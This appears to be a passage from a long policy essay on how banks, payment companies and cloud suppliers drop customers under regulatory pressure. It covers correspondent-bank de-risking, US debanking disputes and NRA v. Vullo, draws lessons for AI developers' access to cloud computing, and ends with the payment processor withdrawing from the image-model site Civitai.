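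Borchert and colleagues asked banks in 28 countries of Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, North Africa and the Middle East why they had lost correspondents, and 91 answered in full. The most common main reason, given by 37%, was that their accounts did not bring in enough business to justify the extra checks. Another 32% blamed stricter enforcement of the laws on money laundering and terrorist finance, and only 3% cited lower demand from their own customers. Banks that kept correspondent services paid on average 35% more for them in 2019 than in 2017.

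The large banks that ended correspondent relationships also blamed regulation. The explanation therefore doesn't come only from the banks they dropped, which had an obvious reason to blame regulation rather than their own weak controls. Collin and colleagues cite a 2015 World Bank survey in which over 60% of large international banks named the cost of checking customers as a cause of the decline. In an International Chamber of Commerce survey of 298 banks a year earlier, over 31% said they had ended relationships because of rising compliance costs.

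Each correspondent decided for itself which accounts to close by comparing what an account earned with what it cost. There was no published standard that a respondent could meet to be sure of keeping its account. If a respondent complained, its correspondent might say that the regulators had left it no choice, while the regulators might say that no rule required the closure. A tenant with a bad screening score faces the same kind of accountability gap. The respondent also had no finding to appeal, since nobody had found it guilty of anything.

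### What happened to exporters

Borchert and colleagues studied firms in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. They used interviews and an online survey to find out when 23 banks in these countries had lost correspondents. They then located the banks' branches and matched them with the accounts of exporting firms in the same village, town or city. They counted a town as affected from the year in which at least one local branch belonged to a bank that had lost a correspondent. On average, about 60% of the branches in an affected town belonged to such banks.

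The study uses difference-in-differences. If exports by firms in an affected town fall by 10% while exports by similar firms elsewhere rise by 5%, the estimated effect is a fall of 15 percentage points. The comparison removes the effect of changes common to both groups, such as a recession. Borchert and colleagues paired each affected exporter with one from the same country and industry that had similar exports, assets and productivity beforehand, which left 23,751 firms in 706 places.

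The design is "staggered" because banks lost their correspondents in different years. Suppose town A was affected in 2014, town B in 2016 and town C never. In 2015 both B and C can serve as comparisons for A, but from 2016 only C can. Older methods would have kept using B, and because B's exports might also have been falling by then, the damage in A could have looked smaller than it was. The newer method compares affected firms only with firms not yet affected.

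A later version of the paper is due to appear in the *Review of Financial Studies*. It concentrates on firms whose own main bank lost a correspondent, rather than on all exporters in an affected town. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by Borchert and De Haas, gives its main results. The two sets of figures describe different groups of firms:

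| Outcome, compared with similar unaffected firms | Exporters whose main bank lost a correspondent (2024) | All exporters in an affected town (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exporting, at first | 5.2 points lower | 3.8 points lower |
| Chance of exporting, after four years | 19.8 points lower | 35.2 points lower |
| Value of exports | 57% lower after four years | 53% lower after two years |
| Number of employees | Lower at many firms | 3.3% lower within a year, 11.8% lower after four |

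Firms tried to sell more at home instead. In the 2023 version, domestic sales barely rose in the first two years and grew somewhat after that, but not enough to make up for the lost exports, so total revenue fell. The forthcoming version, *Broken Relationships* (Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues), reports that some firms "cease operations entirely", though neither its abstract nor the column gives a number.

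The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Exports in affected and unaffected towns moved in much the same way before the banks lost their correspondents, as the method requires, although a second way of estimating the effects found small differences. The towns' earlier economic and banking conditions also did not predict which towns would be affected, which makes it less likely that correspondents simply left places already in decline.

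The four-year figures are less reliable. They show firms whose own bank lost a correspondent suffering less than the average exporter in their town, although one would expect these firms to suffer more, as they did at first. One reason may be that records of a firm's main bank exist mostly for larger firms, which cope better. Another may be that fewer firms can be followed for so long. When Borchert and colleagues linked firms to their main banks in the 2023 version, the first-year estimate rested on 5,441 newly affected firms and the four-year estimate on 1,422.

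According to the column, smaller and younger firms lost the most because they found it especially hard to switch banks. Firms also lost more if their bank had few correspondents, since losing even one could leave the bank without enough ways to make foreign payments. Exporters evidently could not move easily to an unaffected bank in the same town, or the average exporter in an affected town would have lost much less.

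Even exporters in unaffected towns were slightly less likely to export when many firms in their industry had been affected. Borchert and colleagues suggest that some foreign buyers may have stopped buying from the country altogether. A correspondent bank that closed an account in one town may therefore have hurt firms in another town whose banks it had never dealt with.

The same economists also compared whole countries, using trade statistics for 17 emerging European markets, though this analysis has a weaker design. It compares trade in the years before and after the BNP Paribas fine in countries that lost many correspondents (19% on average) and countries that lost few (7%). Export growth was about 8 percentage points lower in the countries that lost many, where it had averaged 15% before the fine. Import growth was 24 points lower.

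Other events between mid-2014 and mid-2015, including Russia's war on Ukraine and a sharp rise in the dollar, could also have affected trade. The results stayed much the same when the economists left out trade with Russia and Ukraine and adjusted for the exchange rate. But their count of lost correspondents runs from 2011 to 2016, so it includes some that left before the fine and some that left well after the trade figures end. The country results support the firm-level ones but add little precision.

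### Whether the closures reduced crime

It is hard to know whether the closures stopped enough crime to justify this damage, because launderers hide what they do and nobody has a reliable measure of how much money is laundered.

Collin and colleagues studied this question using the Financial Action Task Force's "greylist" of countries that do too little to prevent money laundering. A listing signals to banks that payments involving the country need more scrutiny. The Task Force added over fifty countries between 2010 and 2015. Using SWIFT's monthly counts of payments between customers in different countries from 2004 to mid-2014, they found that a listed country received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad. The number of payments it sent did not change consistently.

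That pattern isn't encouraging, because a corrupt official who wants to hide stolen money abroad has to send it out of the country, and outgoing payments did not measurably fall. Incoming payments, which did fall, include wages that migrants send home and money for aid projects. Some of the missing payments may have been criminal, but payment counts don't show whether they were abandoned crimes, honest transfers that became too expensive, or money that travelled as cash instead.

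The study also did not find that the fall came mainly from countries with strict enforcement, where banks had most to fear from regulators. If anything, payments from countries with weak controls were more likely to fall, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to fear of penalties. However, *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) found that the risk of money laundering adds more to the cost of payments in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement.

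Stronger rules seem to help catch more launderers. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, uses differences in when the Task Force inspected countries to estimate the effects of its inspections. Inspections raised the number of detected laundering cases by 37%, but had no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking, the crimes that produce much of the money. Stronger policies also reduced trade between countries by 4%, mostly in goods that are easy to use for laundering, so some criminals may have lost a way to move money. But the study covers national rules as a whole, so it cannot show whether dropping respondent banks contributed to these effects.

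Closures could have made crime harder to detect. The FSB (2019) warned that the loss of correspondent banks might push some payments "underground", where no bank keeps a record of them. Payments that stay in the banking system but take a longer route also pass through more banks that know neither the sender nor the recipient. Exporters' losses from the closures were large and fairly well measured, but nobody has been able to show a benefit.

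### The commercial explanation

Some people in the business doubted that regulation was mainly responsible. In TXF News' *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking*, Rudolf Putz of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development said withdrawal was still a commercial decision, and Marc Auboin of the World Trade Organization said global evidence of a regulatory cause was lacking. Banks' technology costs were also rising. Checking a small respondent bank costs about as much as checking a large one, so small ones became unprofitable first.

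Low interest rates also contributed to the withdrawal. A respondent bank keeps money in its account at the correspondent bank, and the correspondent can earn interest on that money. This income nearly vanished in the 2010s, when rates were close to zero. GTR's *EBRD takes on de-risking as Russian sanctions bite* quotes bankers who expected higher rates to revive correspondent banking, and one who said their bank had already expanded. This suggests that fines were not the only reason banks had pulled out.

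But a commercial decision can still be a response to regulation. A simple inequality shows how the two fit together. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. A supplier drops a customer if

m < c + qF

Here m is the yearly margin the customer brings in before the cost of checks, c is the yearly cost of checking the customer, q is the probability that serving the customer leads to a penalty that year, and F is the size of the penalty. Low interest rates reduced m. Stricter rules raised c, and the fines of 2012 and 2014 led banks to expect a larger F. A bank that closed an account because it was no longer profitable was making a commercial decision, but regulators had helped make the account unprofitable.

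Suppose a bank has 1,000 small respondents. Each brings in a $50,000 margin and costs $30,000 to check. Ten of them are laundering money, and each of those ten will lead to a $10 million penalty. The bank cannot tell which ten they are, so q is 1% for every respondent.

$30,000 + 1% × $10,000,000 = $130,000

Each customer has an expected cost of $130,000 but brings in only $50,000, so keeping all 1,000 would lose the bank $80 million a year. The bank drops them all, including the 990 that were harmless. This is sensible from its own point of view, but it harms those 990 banks and their customers, and the bank has no reason to take that harm into account.

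The checking cost in this example is plausible. According to a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which Collin and colleagues cite, one British bank said enhanced checks could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent account that typically cost no more than £2,400 to maintain.

More accurate checks would let the bank keep its harmless customers, but the checks would have to be very good. If the bank could spend $35,000 per customer on a check that caught nine of the ten launderers and flagged no harmless customers, the risk from each of the remaining 991 would fall to about 0.1%. Each would have an expected cost of roughly $45,000, and the bank would keep them. If the check caught only eight launderers, the expected cost would be about $55,000 and the bank would still drop everyone.

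### How standard-setters responded

In November 2015 the FSB adopted a four-point plan to deal with the decline. It would measure the problem, clarify what regulators expected of banks, help the affected countries improve their supervision, and give correspondents better tools for checking respondents. By November 2018 the international parts of the plan were largely in place, and the FSB (2018) was turning to monitoring. It still described access to correspondent banks as a "critical issue" in some regions. The number of relationships kept falling, by another 4% in 2020. The plan may have slowed the decline, but it did not reverse it.

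US authorities also began to discourage de-risking, GTR reports. Then, in February 2025, the Financial Action Task Force changed its standards to require measures "proportionate" to the risk instead of "commensurate" with it, and told countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. The aim was to stop banks from treating every customer in a risky category as dangerous.

Simpler checks reduce the cost of checking, c, which helps customers who were only slightly unprofitable. They would not have saved the 1,000 respondents in the example, because the expected penalty of $100,000 would be twice the margin even if checking cost nothing. A bank in that position needs to know that a supervisor will not punish it for an honest mistake after a simplified check, and an international standard cannot guarantee how an American prosecutor will act.

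Borchert and De Haas favour shared databases that correspondent banks could use to verify their respondent banks' customers, and wider use of standard identity codes for companies. Both would make checks cheaper and might make them more accurate. That seems more promising than asking banks to accept losses.

### What this implies for AI developers

The same calculation gives a very different result for a large customer. Suppose a cloud company earns a margin of $5 billion a year from a leading AI developer and spends $50 million a year checking it. The probability of a penalty is again 1%, but the penalty is now $10 billion, larger than the one BNP Paribas paid.

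$50,000,000 + 1% × $10,000,000,000 = $150,000,000

The expected cost is $150 million, or 3% of the margin, so the cloud company keeps the customer. It would do so even if it thought the probability of the penalty was 49%. A margin this large is plausible, given how much Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon alone.

If governments penalise cloud companies for what their customers do, the cloud companies may drop small AI developers and keep the largest. That would cut off many harmless start-ups while sparing the few companies able to train the models that the rules were written for. Banking offers some support for this prediction, since small respondent banks were the least profitable to check and small exporters suffered most from the closures.

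The result depends heavily on the ratio of the penalty to the margin. The penalty is 200 times the customer's yearly margin in the banking example but only twice in the cloud example. If the small customer's penalty were also twice its margin, or $100,000, the expected cost of serving it would be $31,000 and the bank would keep it. But raising the large customer's penalty to 200 times the margin would mean a fine of $1 trillion, which no cloud company could pay. Regulators who want to avoid the bias therefore have to limit penalties for small customers and find some way other than fines to make suppliers careful about large ones.

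The rules could also exempt small developers. Under Egan and Heim's threshold, a cloud company would have no new reason to avoid a start-up with a few hundred chips. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that cloud companies would drop customers as banks did. It would be a weaker reason under a rule with no threshold, like the identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

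Much would also depend on exactly what the government punished. If a cloud company were liable only for skipping the checks, qF would be close to zero once it had done them, and it would keep any customer whose margin covered the cost of checking. Egan and Heim's penalties for deliberate breaches are close to this approach. Banks also had some reason to think that careful checks would count in their favour, but many evidently did not trust regulators to agree afterwards that the checks had been good enough. A licensing scheme would spare cloud companies that worry.

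A small developer that lost its cloud account might find another more easily than small banks found new correspondent banks, because it needs few chips and many smaller companies rent them out. But those companies would face the same penalties and might also decide that small developers aren't worth the risk. The companies most willing to accept them could be those with too little money to pay a large fine, and these are unlikely to be the most careful at checking their customers.

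## Account closures in the United States and the pressure behind them

Banks that dropped foreign respondent banks could cite public fines as a reason. Inside the United States, banks have closed the accounts of payday lenders, gun sellers, cryptocurrency companies and many ordinary people, often without giving a reason. Some of these customers and many politicians believe that officials privately pressed the banks to close the accounts. Others think the banks made ordinary decisions about risk that they were entitled to make. The cause matters to an AI developer because a law that restrains officials would not stop a bank from closing an account on its own initiative.

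### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, an investigation to find merchants that defrauded consumers. These included some payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high interest. Prosecutors focused on the banks and payment processors that moved the merchants' money, which is the gatekeeper method Kraakman had described.

In *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee accused the Justice Department of trying to "choke out" legal companies that it considered high-risk or objectionable. They concluded that the department had forced banks to drop a wide variety of legitimate merchants.

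Banks could guess which customers the Justice Department had in mind from a list of over 30 categories of "high-risk" merchant that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had published about two years earlier. The FDIC insures deposits and was then the main federal supervisor of more than 4,500 banks. The Justice Department included the list in its slides about the operation. A second staff report, the House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's Involvement in "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), criticized the FDIC for grouping coin dealers and ammunition sellers with Ponzi schemes without ever explaining why. The FDIC withdrew the list in mid-2014 and later urged banks to judge customers individually, according to *The Choking Continues After Choke Point*, an opinion piece in American Banker.

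It is less clear how many closures officials caused. The FDIC's inspector general, an independent auditor within the agency, called the FDIC's role in Operation Choke Point "inconsequential" but found that some officials had departed from the agency's written policy, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Role 'Inconsequential' to Operation Choke Point* (2015). A more damaging inquiry by the inspector general found that FDIC officials had used what they termed "strong moral suasion" on three banks that lent money against customers' expected tax refunds, and all three gave up the business, according to the Federalist Society's *When Bank Supervision Steps Out of Bounds*. Officials could evidently push a bank out of a lawful business without a rule against it, but the evidence that they did this to whole industries is weaker.

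### How supervisors used reputation risk

Supervisors could object to a bank's lawful customer because they examined banks for reputation risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, included it among nine kinds of risk when it reorganised its examinations in 1995. The FDIC added it to its manuals in the same decade. An examiner who thought a customer was bad for a bank's reputation could mention it to the managers, criticise the bank in writing or lower one of its ratings.

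The examiner's disapproval works like a penalty in the inequality m < c + qF. A gun shop's account might earn a bank $3,000 a year, too little to justify a dispute with the agency that will decide on the bank's next merger. An unwanted customer can usually try another bank, but this works less well if the same agency supervises thousands of the alternatives.

When the OCC and the FDIC (2026) abolished the reputation risk standard, they conceded that they had never been able to explain how a bank should measure that risk or which customers posed it. They also acknowledged that some judgements had reflected the personal views of staff. The OCC found that, after accounting for a bank's other ratings, the reputation rating did not help predict whether the bank would fail.

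Some commenters on the rule defended the concept of reputation risk by citing the bank failures of spring 2023, when depositors lost confidence and withdrew their money. The agencies replied that those depositors had doubted the banks' finances, which examiners already check. That seems right, although President Trump had already ordered the agencies to drop the concept, so they had little reason to look for arguments in its favour.

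### The dispute over crypto companies

Cryptocurrency companies revived the accusation under President Biden. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent 25 letters to 24 banks interested in crypto business, asking them to pause. In February 2025, shortly before a court deadline, the FDIC released 175 documents about its dealings with these and other banks. Its acting chairman, Travis Hill, wrote that supervisors had met banks' requests with repeated questions, months of silence or instructions to stop, and that "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying". Hill had criticised the policy before taking charge. The agency had blacked out parts of the 25 letters, and the House Oversight Committee (2025) asked for full copies.

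The documents are good evidence that supervisors discouraged a lawful activity without a published rule. They are weaker evidence about closed accounts, because they mostly concern products and services that banks wanted to offer. A bank that doesn't sell bitcoin can still hold a crypto exchange's payroll account.

The claim about accounts rests more on a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2025) on what critics already called "Operation Choke Point 2.0". According to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee Republicans release report on digital asset debanking* (2025), the staff counted at least 30 affected crypto companies and people, and blamed informal guidance, broad official discretion and enforcement. The report also includes a warning that "any legal American industry could be next". Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould endorsed the findings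 in an OCC statement (2025).

Supervisors had reason to worry about crypto. The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and two banks with many crypto customers, Silvergate and Signature, closed the following March. But the FDIC had not worked out how large the risks were, according to an audit by its inspector general covered in PYMNTS's *Inspector General Report Points to Banks' Cybersecurity Risks*. The audit also found that the agency's process for giving banks feedback was unclear, which left banks unable to find out how to satisfy it.

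### The 2025 order and the review of nine banks

On 7 August 2025 Trump signed an executive order on debanking. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the order required regulators to remove reputation risk from their manuals and to review banks' past and current policies. Regulators could punish banks that had engaged in "politicized or unlawful debanking" with fines or consent decrees. Lenders supervised by the Small Business Administration would have to make reasonable efforts to take back customers they had unlawfully refused.

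The order therefore blamed both officials and banks, and it used official power to reverse the earlier pressure on banks. In September the OCC announced that it would consider a bank's record on debanking when deciding on licences and rating its service to local communities, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal and State Efforts Intensify Focus on Debanking*. A bank that wants permission to expand now has a reason to keep customers it would rather drop.

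The OCC (2025) asked the nine largest national banks it supervises, including JPMorgan Chase and BMO, for information on whether they had refused customers over politics, religion or lawful business. In preliminary findings published in December, it reported that the banks had policies restricting nine sectors between 2020 and 2023. It was still reviewing thousands of documents from 2020 to 2025 and nearly 100,000 complaints.

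| Sector | Banks with restrictions, in the OCC's words | Reasons the OCC reports |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic oil and gas | Most | Climate commitments |
| Coal mining and coal power | Most | Protests, headlines, "social risk" |
| Firearms and ammunition | Several | Divided public opinion, gun violence |
| Private prisons | Most | Appearing to profit from imprisonment |
| Payday lending, debt collection, repossession | No number given | Aggressive collection, harm to poorer people |
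| Tobacco and e-cigarettes | Many | Bad press, activists |
| Adult entertainment | Some | None given |
| Political committees and parties | Several | None given |
| Crypto and other digital assets | Many | Mostly financial crime |

These policies show that the banks considered their customers' public image. One bank restricted activities that, "while not illegal, are contrary to [the bank's] values". But the OCC counts a policy as a restriction even if it only requires a more senior employee to approve the business. Suppose two banks each send every loan application from a private prison company to a committee, and one committee approves 19 out of 20 while the other approves none. The table would show both banks the same way, and neither bank would have a record of a company that read the policy and never applied.

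Many of the restrictions concern loans, and refusing to finance a new coal mine is much less drastic than closing the mining company's current account. The OCC gives no number of refusals, closures or customers affected, and wrote that it was still assessing how banks had applied the policies. A written policy also cannot show why a bank refused a particular customer, since a gun dealer in a restricted sector, for example, may also have had bad credit.

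The OCC links these policies to climate campaigns, activists, journalists and the banks' own values. It does not identify officials as their source or report that a supervisor asked for any of them. Banks disclosed several of the climate policies in their annual reports. For crypto, the sector with the best documented official pressure, the usual recorded reason was financial crime. Supervisors could still have influenced banks that gave this reason, but the findings don't establish that they did.

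Some banks also had rules for individual customers. One bank noted that "clients previously or currently subject to negative media and/or ..." might need closer review, a description that would fit most of the large AI developers.

### What complaints show

Customer complaints offer little evidence that US banks often close accounts over politics. Reuters searched 8,361 detailed complaints about closed accounts that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had received since 2012 (*Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order*, Insurance Journal, 2025). Only 35, or 0.4%, contained any of the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian", and none of those offered proof of bias.

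The search was crude and would have missed customers who wrote "Republican", "Muslim" or "my gun shop". The complaints also concern checking and savings accounts, so they provide little evidence about loans to coal companies. Brian Knight of the Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal group that supports the order, also cautioned that banks need not disclose much to customers they drop, and customers cannot complain about a reason they never learn.

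Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee found hundreds of complaints about accounts closed without explanation. They also counted 451 complaints of improper closure against Chime, which offers consumer accounts through an app, and 114 against PayPal and Venmo. American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* reports that many customers waited 30 to 60 days to get their money back, and that closures rose as regulators paid more attention to money laundering. The closures look more like clumsy fraud screening than a political campaign, though complaints alone cannot prove it.

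In 2023 the British private bank Coutts closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage, who then used data-protection law to obtain the bank's file on him. It showed that staff had discussed both his political views and the commercial case for keeping him. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority then collected figures from 34 banks and payment companies, and none reported closing an account mainly because of a customer's political views in the year to June 2023. They more often cited inactivity or suspected financial crime. However, the companies were reporting on their own conduct, and "mainly" could exclude cases like Farage's, which involved several reasons.

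### Why customers seldom learn the reason

Secrecy rules help to explain why a bank may close an account without giving a reason. American banks cannot legally tell a customer that they have reported a suspicious transaction to the Treasury, because a warning would help a real launderer. They can give other reasons for a closure, but if a bank explained every closure except those that followed a report, a customer who got no explanation could guess that there had been one. The safest course for the bank is therefore not to explain any closures.

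The other kind protects supervisors. Examiners' reports and comments legally belong to the agency, and a bank generally needs permission to disclose them. This lets examiners be frank, and it prevents a critical report from starting a run on a bank. It also means that if an examiner objects to a customer and the bank closes the account, the bank may not be free to disclose the objection. JPMorgan has asked regulators to allow more openness about closures.

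Secrecy also makes it hard to establish who was responsible for a closure, because the bank sends the customer the same short letter whether it closed the account after an examiner's phone call or after a false alarm from its fraud software.

Officials seem to have caused some banks to withdraw from tax-refund loans and crypto products, since the evidence comes from the FDIC's own records and its inspector general. The evidence that officials caused most account closures is much weaker. ProPublica found no evidence that banks had rejected Republicans for their politics at the request of regulators. Nicholas Anthony of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that even the prominent cases involving Christian charities, Muslim customers and the Trump Organization have other possible explanations, such as legal trouble or hard-to-trace foreign transactions. American Banker's *Cato report says administration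 misdiagnosed debanking* covers his report.

But the two explanations overlap. A bank whose examiners ask about reputation every year has good reason to write a policy on it, and may later apply that policy without prompting.

### The 2026 rule and the letters to payment companies

In April 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a final rule, effective 9 June, that removed reputation risk from bank supervision. The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). Examiners may no longer criticise a bank over reputation risk, even in conversation. They also may not encourage a bank to drop a customer for political or religious views, for protected speech, or solely for a lawful business that is politically unpopular, or use money-laundering rules as a pretext for doing so.

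The rule would give an AI developer some protection, because an examiner could not tell a bank to close the developer's account on the grounds that the public is afraid of AI. The examiner could still criticise a bank for lending too much to one industry, an example the agencies give. A bank with billions of dollars in loans to data centres might cut back for that reason, and a developer that depended on those data centres would lose capacity even though the examiner had acted properly.

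The rule does not bind banks. Some commenters wanted banks to give customers written notice, reasons and a way to correct mistakes. Others wanted to forbid banks from dropping customers over their views, even when officials had not pressured the bank. The agencies treated these proposals as outside the scope of the rule, so the customer still bears the loss from a mistaken closure. One commenter described an "economic heckler's veto", in which a powerful customer or investor persuades a bank to drop someone. The rule would not stop a developer's rival from trying this.

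The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has tried to restrain private companies more directly. In March 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned the heads of Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe by letter that denying people service over their political or religious views might break the law against unfair or deceptive business practices and could lead to an investigation. The letters mention press reports about PayPal and Stripe, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Sends Debanking Letters to PayPal, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard* (2026), but Payments Dive notes that the agency cited no specific infractions.

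The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that payment companies have to choose whom they deal with, partly because the government expects them to screen out criminals. They now risk punishment for wrongly refusing a customer as well as for wrongly accepting one. That is fairer to customers than penalizing only one kind of mistake, but companies need to know which decisions would be punished, and they can't learn that from a warning letter that cites no specific violation. The letters are also about politics and religion, so they would not obviously help a merchant that lost its card payments under the networks' content rules, as some AI image generators did.

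### NRA v. Vullo

The Constitution also limits what officials may ask of private companies. The leading case began with Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, began investigating the policy in 2017 and found that it broke state law by insuring people against the consequences of their own intentional crimes.

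In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, met executives of the Lloyd's insurance market later that month and offered to overlook violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent letters encouraging banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA, and in a press release she urged them to join the companies that had already cut ties. The insurers involved in NRA-endorsed policies later admitted breaking the law, paid millions of dollars in fines and agreed not to offer even lawful insurance that the NRA endorsed.

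In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the NRA's claims, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vullo's lawyer denied the claims, the ABA Journal reported, and they never went to trial. An official may not use a private company to punish speech that the official could not punish directly. Courts ask whether the company could reasonably have understood the official, in context, to be threatening government action in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. They look at the official's authority, what the official communicated and how the company reacted. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that such factors are only "guideposts", SCOTUSblog reported.

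An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, and the fact that the insurance really was illegal did not excuse Vullo. Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained that an official might prefer to go through a third party because intermediaries are often "less invested in the speaker's message" (quoted in The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*) and so less willing to annoy a regulator. This applies well to a bank or a cloud company with thousands of other customers.

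Officials still have a good deal of freedom. Vullo could lawfully have condemned the NRA in public, tried to persuade companies to leave it and prosecuted every illegal insurance policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), courts have to separate attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce". The same letter could be either, depending on who sends it and what else the sender has told the recipient.

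The NRA still lost because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. In *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit appeals court found that earlier cases had involved pressure on speakers or on those who carried their speech, such as book distributors and billboard companies, whereas insurers did not carry the NRA's speech. The closest precedent concerned an Illinois sheriff who had demanded that Visa and Mastercard stop allowing their cards to be used to buy advertisements on the website Backpage. The court distinguished that case because blocking the payments directly stopped people from buying advertisements, which are speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's second appeal in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America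 v. Vullo* (2026).

### If an official urged a supplier to drop an AI developer

Suppose a federal official phones a cloud company, calls an AI developer irresponsible, and mentions that the company's government contract is due for renewal. The official has power over something the company wants, and the remark about the contract sounds like a threat. If the company drops the developer the next day, a court could well find coercion. Coercion would be harder to find if the official had no power over the company and had only tried to persuade it, although the Supreme Court has found coercion by a body that could not impose penalties itself.

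The developer would also have to show that the official meant to punish or suppress speech. This would be easiest if its chief executive had just published an article attacking the government's AI policy. Anthropic made a claim of this kind in its dispute with the Pentagon. If the official was worried that the developer's next model would help people make biological weapons, *Vullo* might not apply, however improper the call was. The developer would then have to argue that the official lacked legal authority or had denied it a fair procedure.

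The outcome would be less certain if the official disliked the model's answers, for example because they seemed politically biased. Some American appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, and a developer's decisions about what its model will and won't discuss resemble an editor's. But nobody at the company chooses the words of a particular answer. In a 2025 case about the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. Training a model, or renting chips to do it, is even less expressive. Under *Vullo*, however, the question is whether the official is attacking the customer's speech by cutting off the service. The service itself doesn't have to be speech, and in *Vullo* it was insurance.

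The developer would also have to learn about the call, which the cloud company has little reason to mention, and show that it led to the decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who blamed the government for social media companies' removal of their posts lacked standing to sue, partly because the companies had their own reasons for removing them. If a supplier has a broad policy on harmful customers, the official could likewise argue that the supplier had its own reasons for the decision.

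Since *Vullo*, a state official who copied Vullo's alleged conduct would find it harder to claim the law was unclear. But many officials with power over cloud companies are federal, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people cannot sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. A developer could still ask a court to order the pressure to stop. It would need that order quickly, but the NRA's case against Vullo, which began in May 2018, lasted nearly eight years.

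## How card payments were withdrawn from AI image generators

Civitai, a website where people share AI models for making pictures, lost the ability to take card payments in May 2025, when its payment processor decided to stop serving it. No court or regulator had ordered the processor to do so. Civitai needed almost five months to find another processor, which took on only the part of the business without sexual content.

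People used some of the models on Civitai to make sexual pictures of real women without their consent. Much of the site's other material was lawful, and Civitai removed a good deal of both in response to the payment companies' demands. Civitai is far smaller than a frontier AI developer. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026), it had about 3 million registered users in November 2024 and had raised a little over $5 million from investors. But it published its side of the dispute as it happened, which few businesses in its position do.

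### How a card network's rule reaches a website

Suppose an image site accepts Mastercard. The site has a contract with a processor, not with Mastercard. The processor has a contract with an acquiring bank (the bank that collects card payments for merchants), and the acquiring bank has one with Mastercard. If the site breaks a Mastercard rule, Mastercard can fine the bank. The bank will try to recover the fine from the processor, and the processor from the site.

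Mastercard's rules forbid illegal transactions and any transaction that, in Mastercard's "sole discretion", may damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its brand. The rules give examples, including images of nonconsensual sex and of bestiality, but the list ends with anything else Mastercard considers unacceptable.

Nobody has published exactly where that line is, so a bank stays well inside it. The processor doesn't know how much the bank will tolerate, so it adds a margin of its own. Even with a published speed limit of 60 mph, a haulage firm that is afraid of losing its licence may fit its lorries with limiters set at 56, and a driver who is afraid of losing the job may stay at 50.

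Payment processors can interpret a rule broadly. The adult subscription site Fansly effectively banned furries, who dress up as or draw humanlike animals, because processors had classified "some anthropomorphic content as simulated bestiality", according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*. Mastercard's examples mention bestiality but not people in animal costumes.

A long chain also makes it hard to find out who decided. In July 2025 Valve, which runs the computer game store Steam, removed a number of sexual games. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken to the processors and their banks but would not speak to Valve. It added that the processors had cited Mastercard's rule on brand damage. Both statements could be true, which leaves a game's author with nobody to appeal to. PC Gamer's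 *Itch.io is 'actively reaching out to other payment processors'* reports that itch.io, a smaller store under the same pressure, said it had "limited ability to push back" compared with Valve.

### Civitai's dispute with its processors

Most of the models on Civitai are LoRAs, small add-on files that let a large image model draw something new, such as a style, a pose or a particular person. Users can download them and run them on their own computers, or pay Civitai to generate pictures on its machines. Payment is in a site currency called Buzz, at 1,000 Buzz to the dollar.

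Card payments were much harder for Civitai to replace than OctoML, a supplier it had lost earlier. OctoML provided the computing power for Civitai's image generator and began blocking some requests after 404 Media, a technology news site, investigated abuse on Civitai. Within days Civitai wrote that it had found a potential replacement, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

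Civitai's trouble with payment processors began in January 2025. The company later told its users that processors had demanded it remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments, and that better moderation would not be enough (Civitai, 2025). The processors have not published their own account. Civitai had moved to a payment company called Paddle in summer 2024 (Civitai, *Paddle*, 2024), but it did not say in its notices which processor eventually left.

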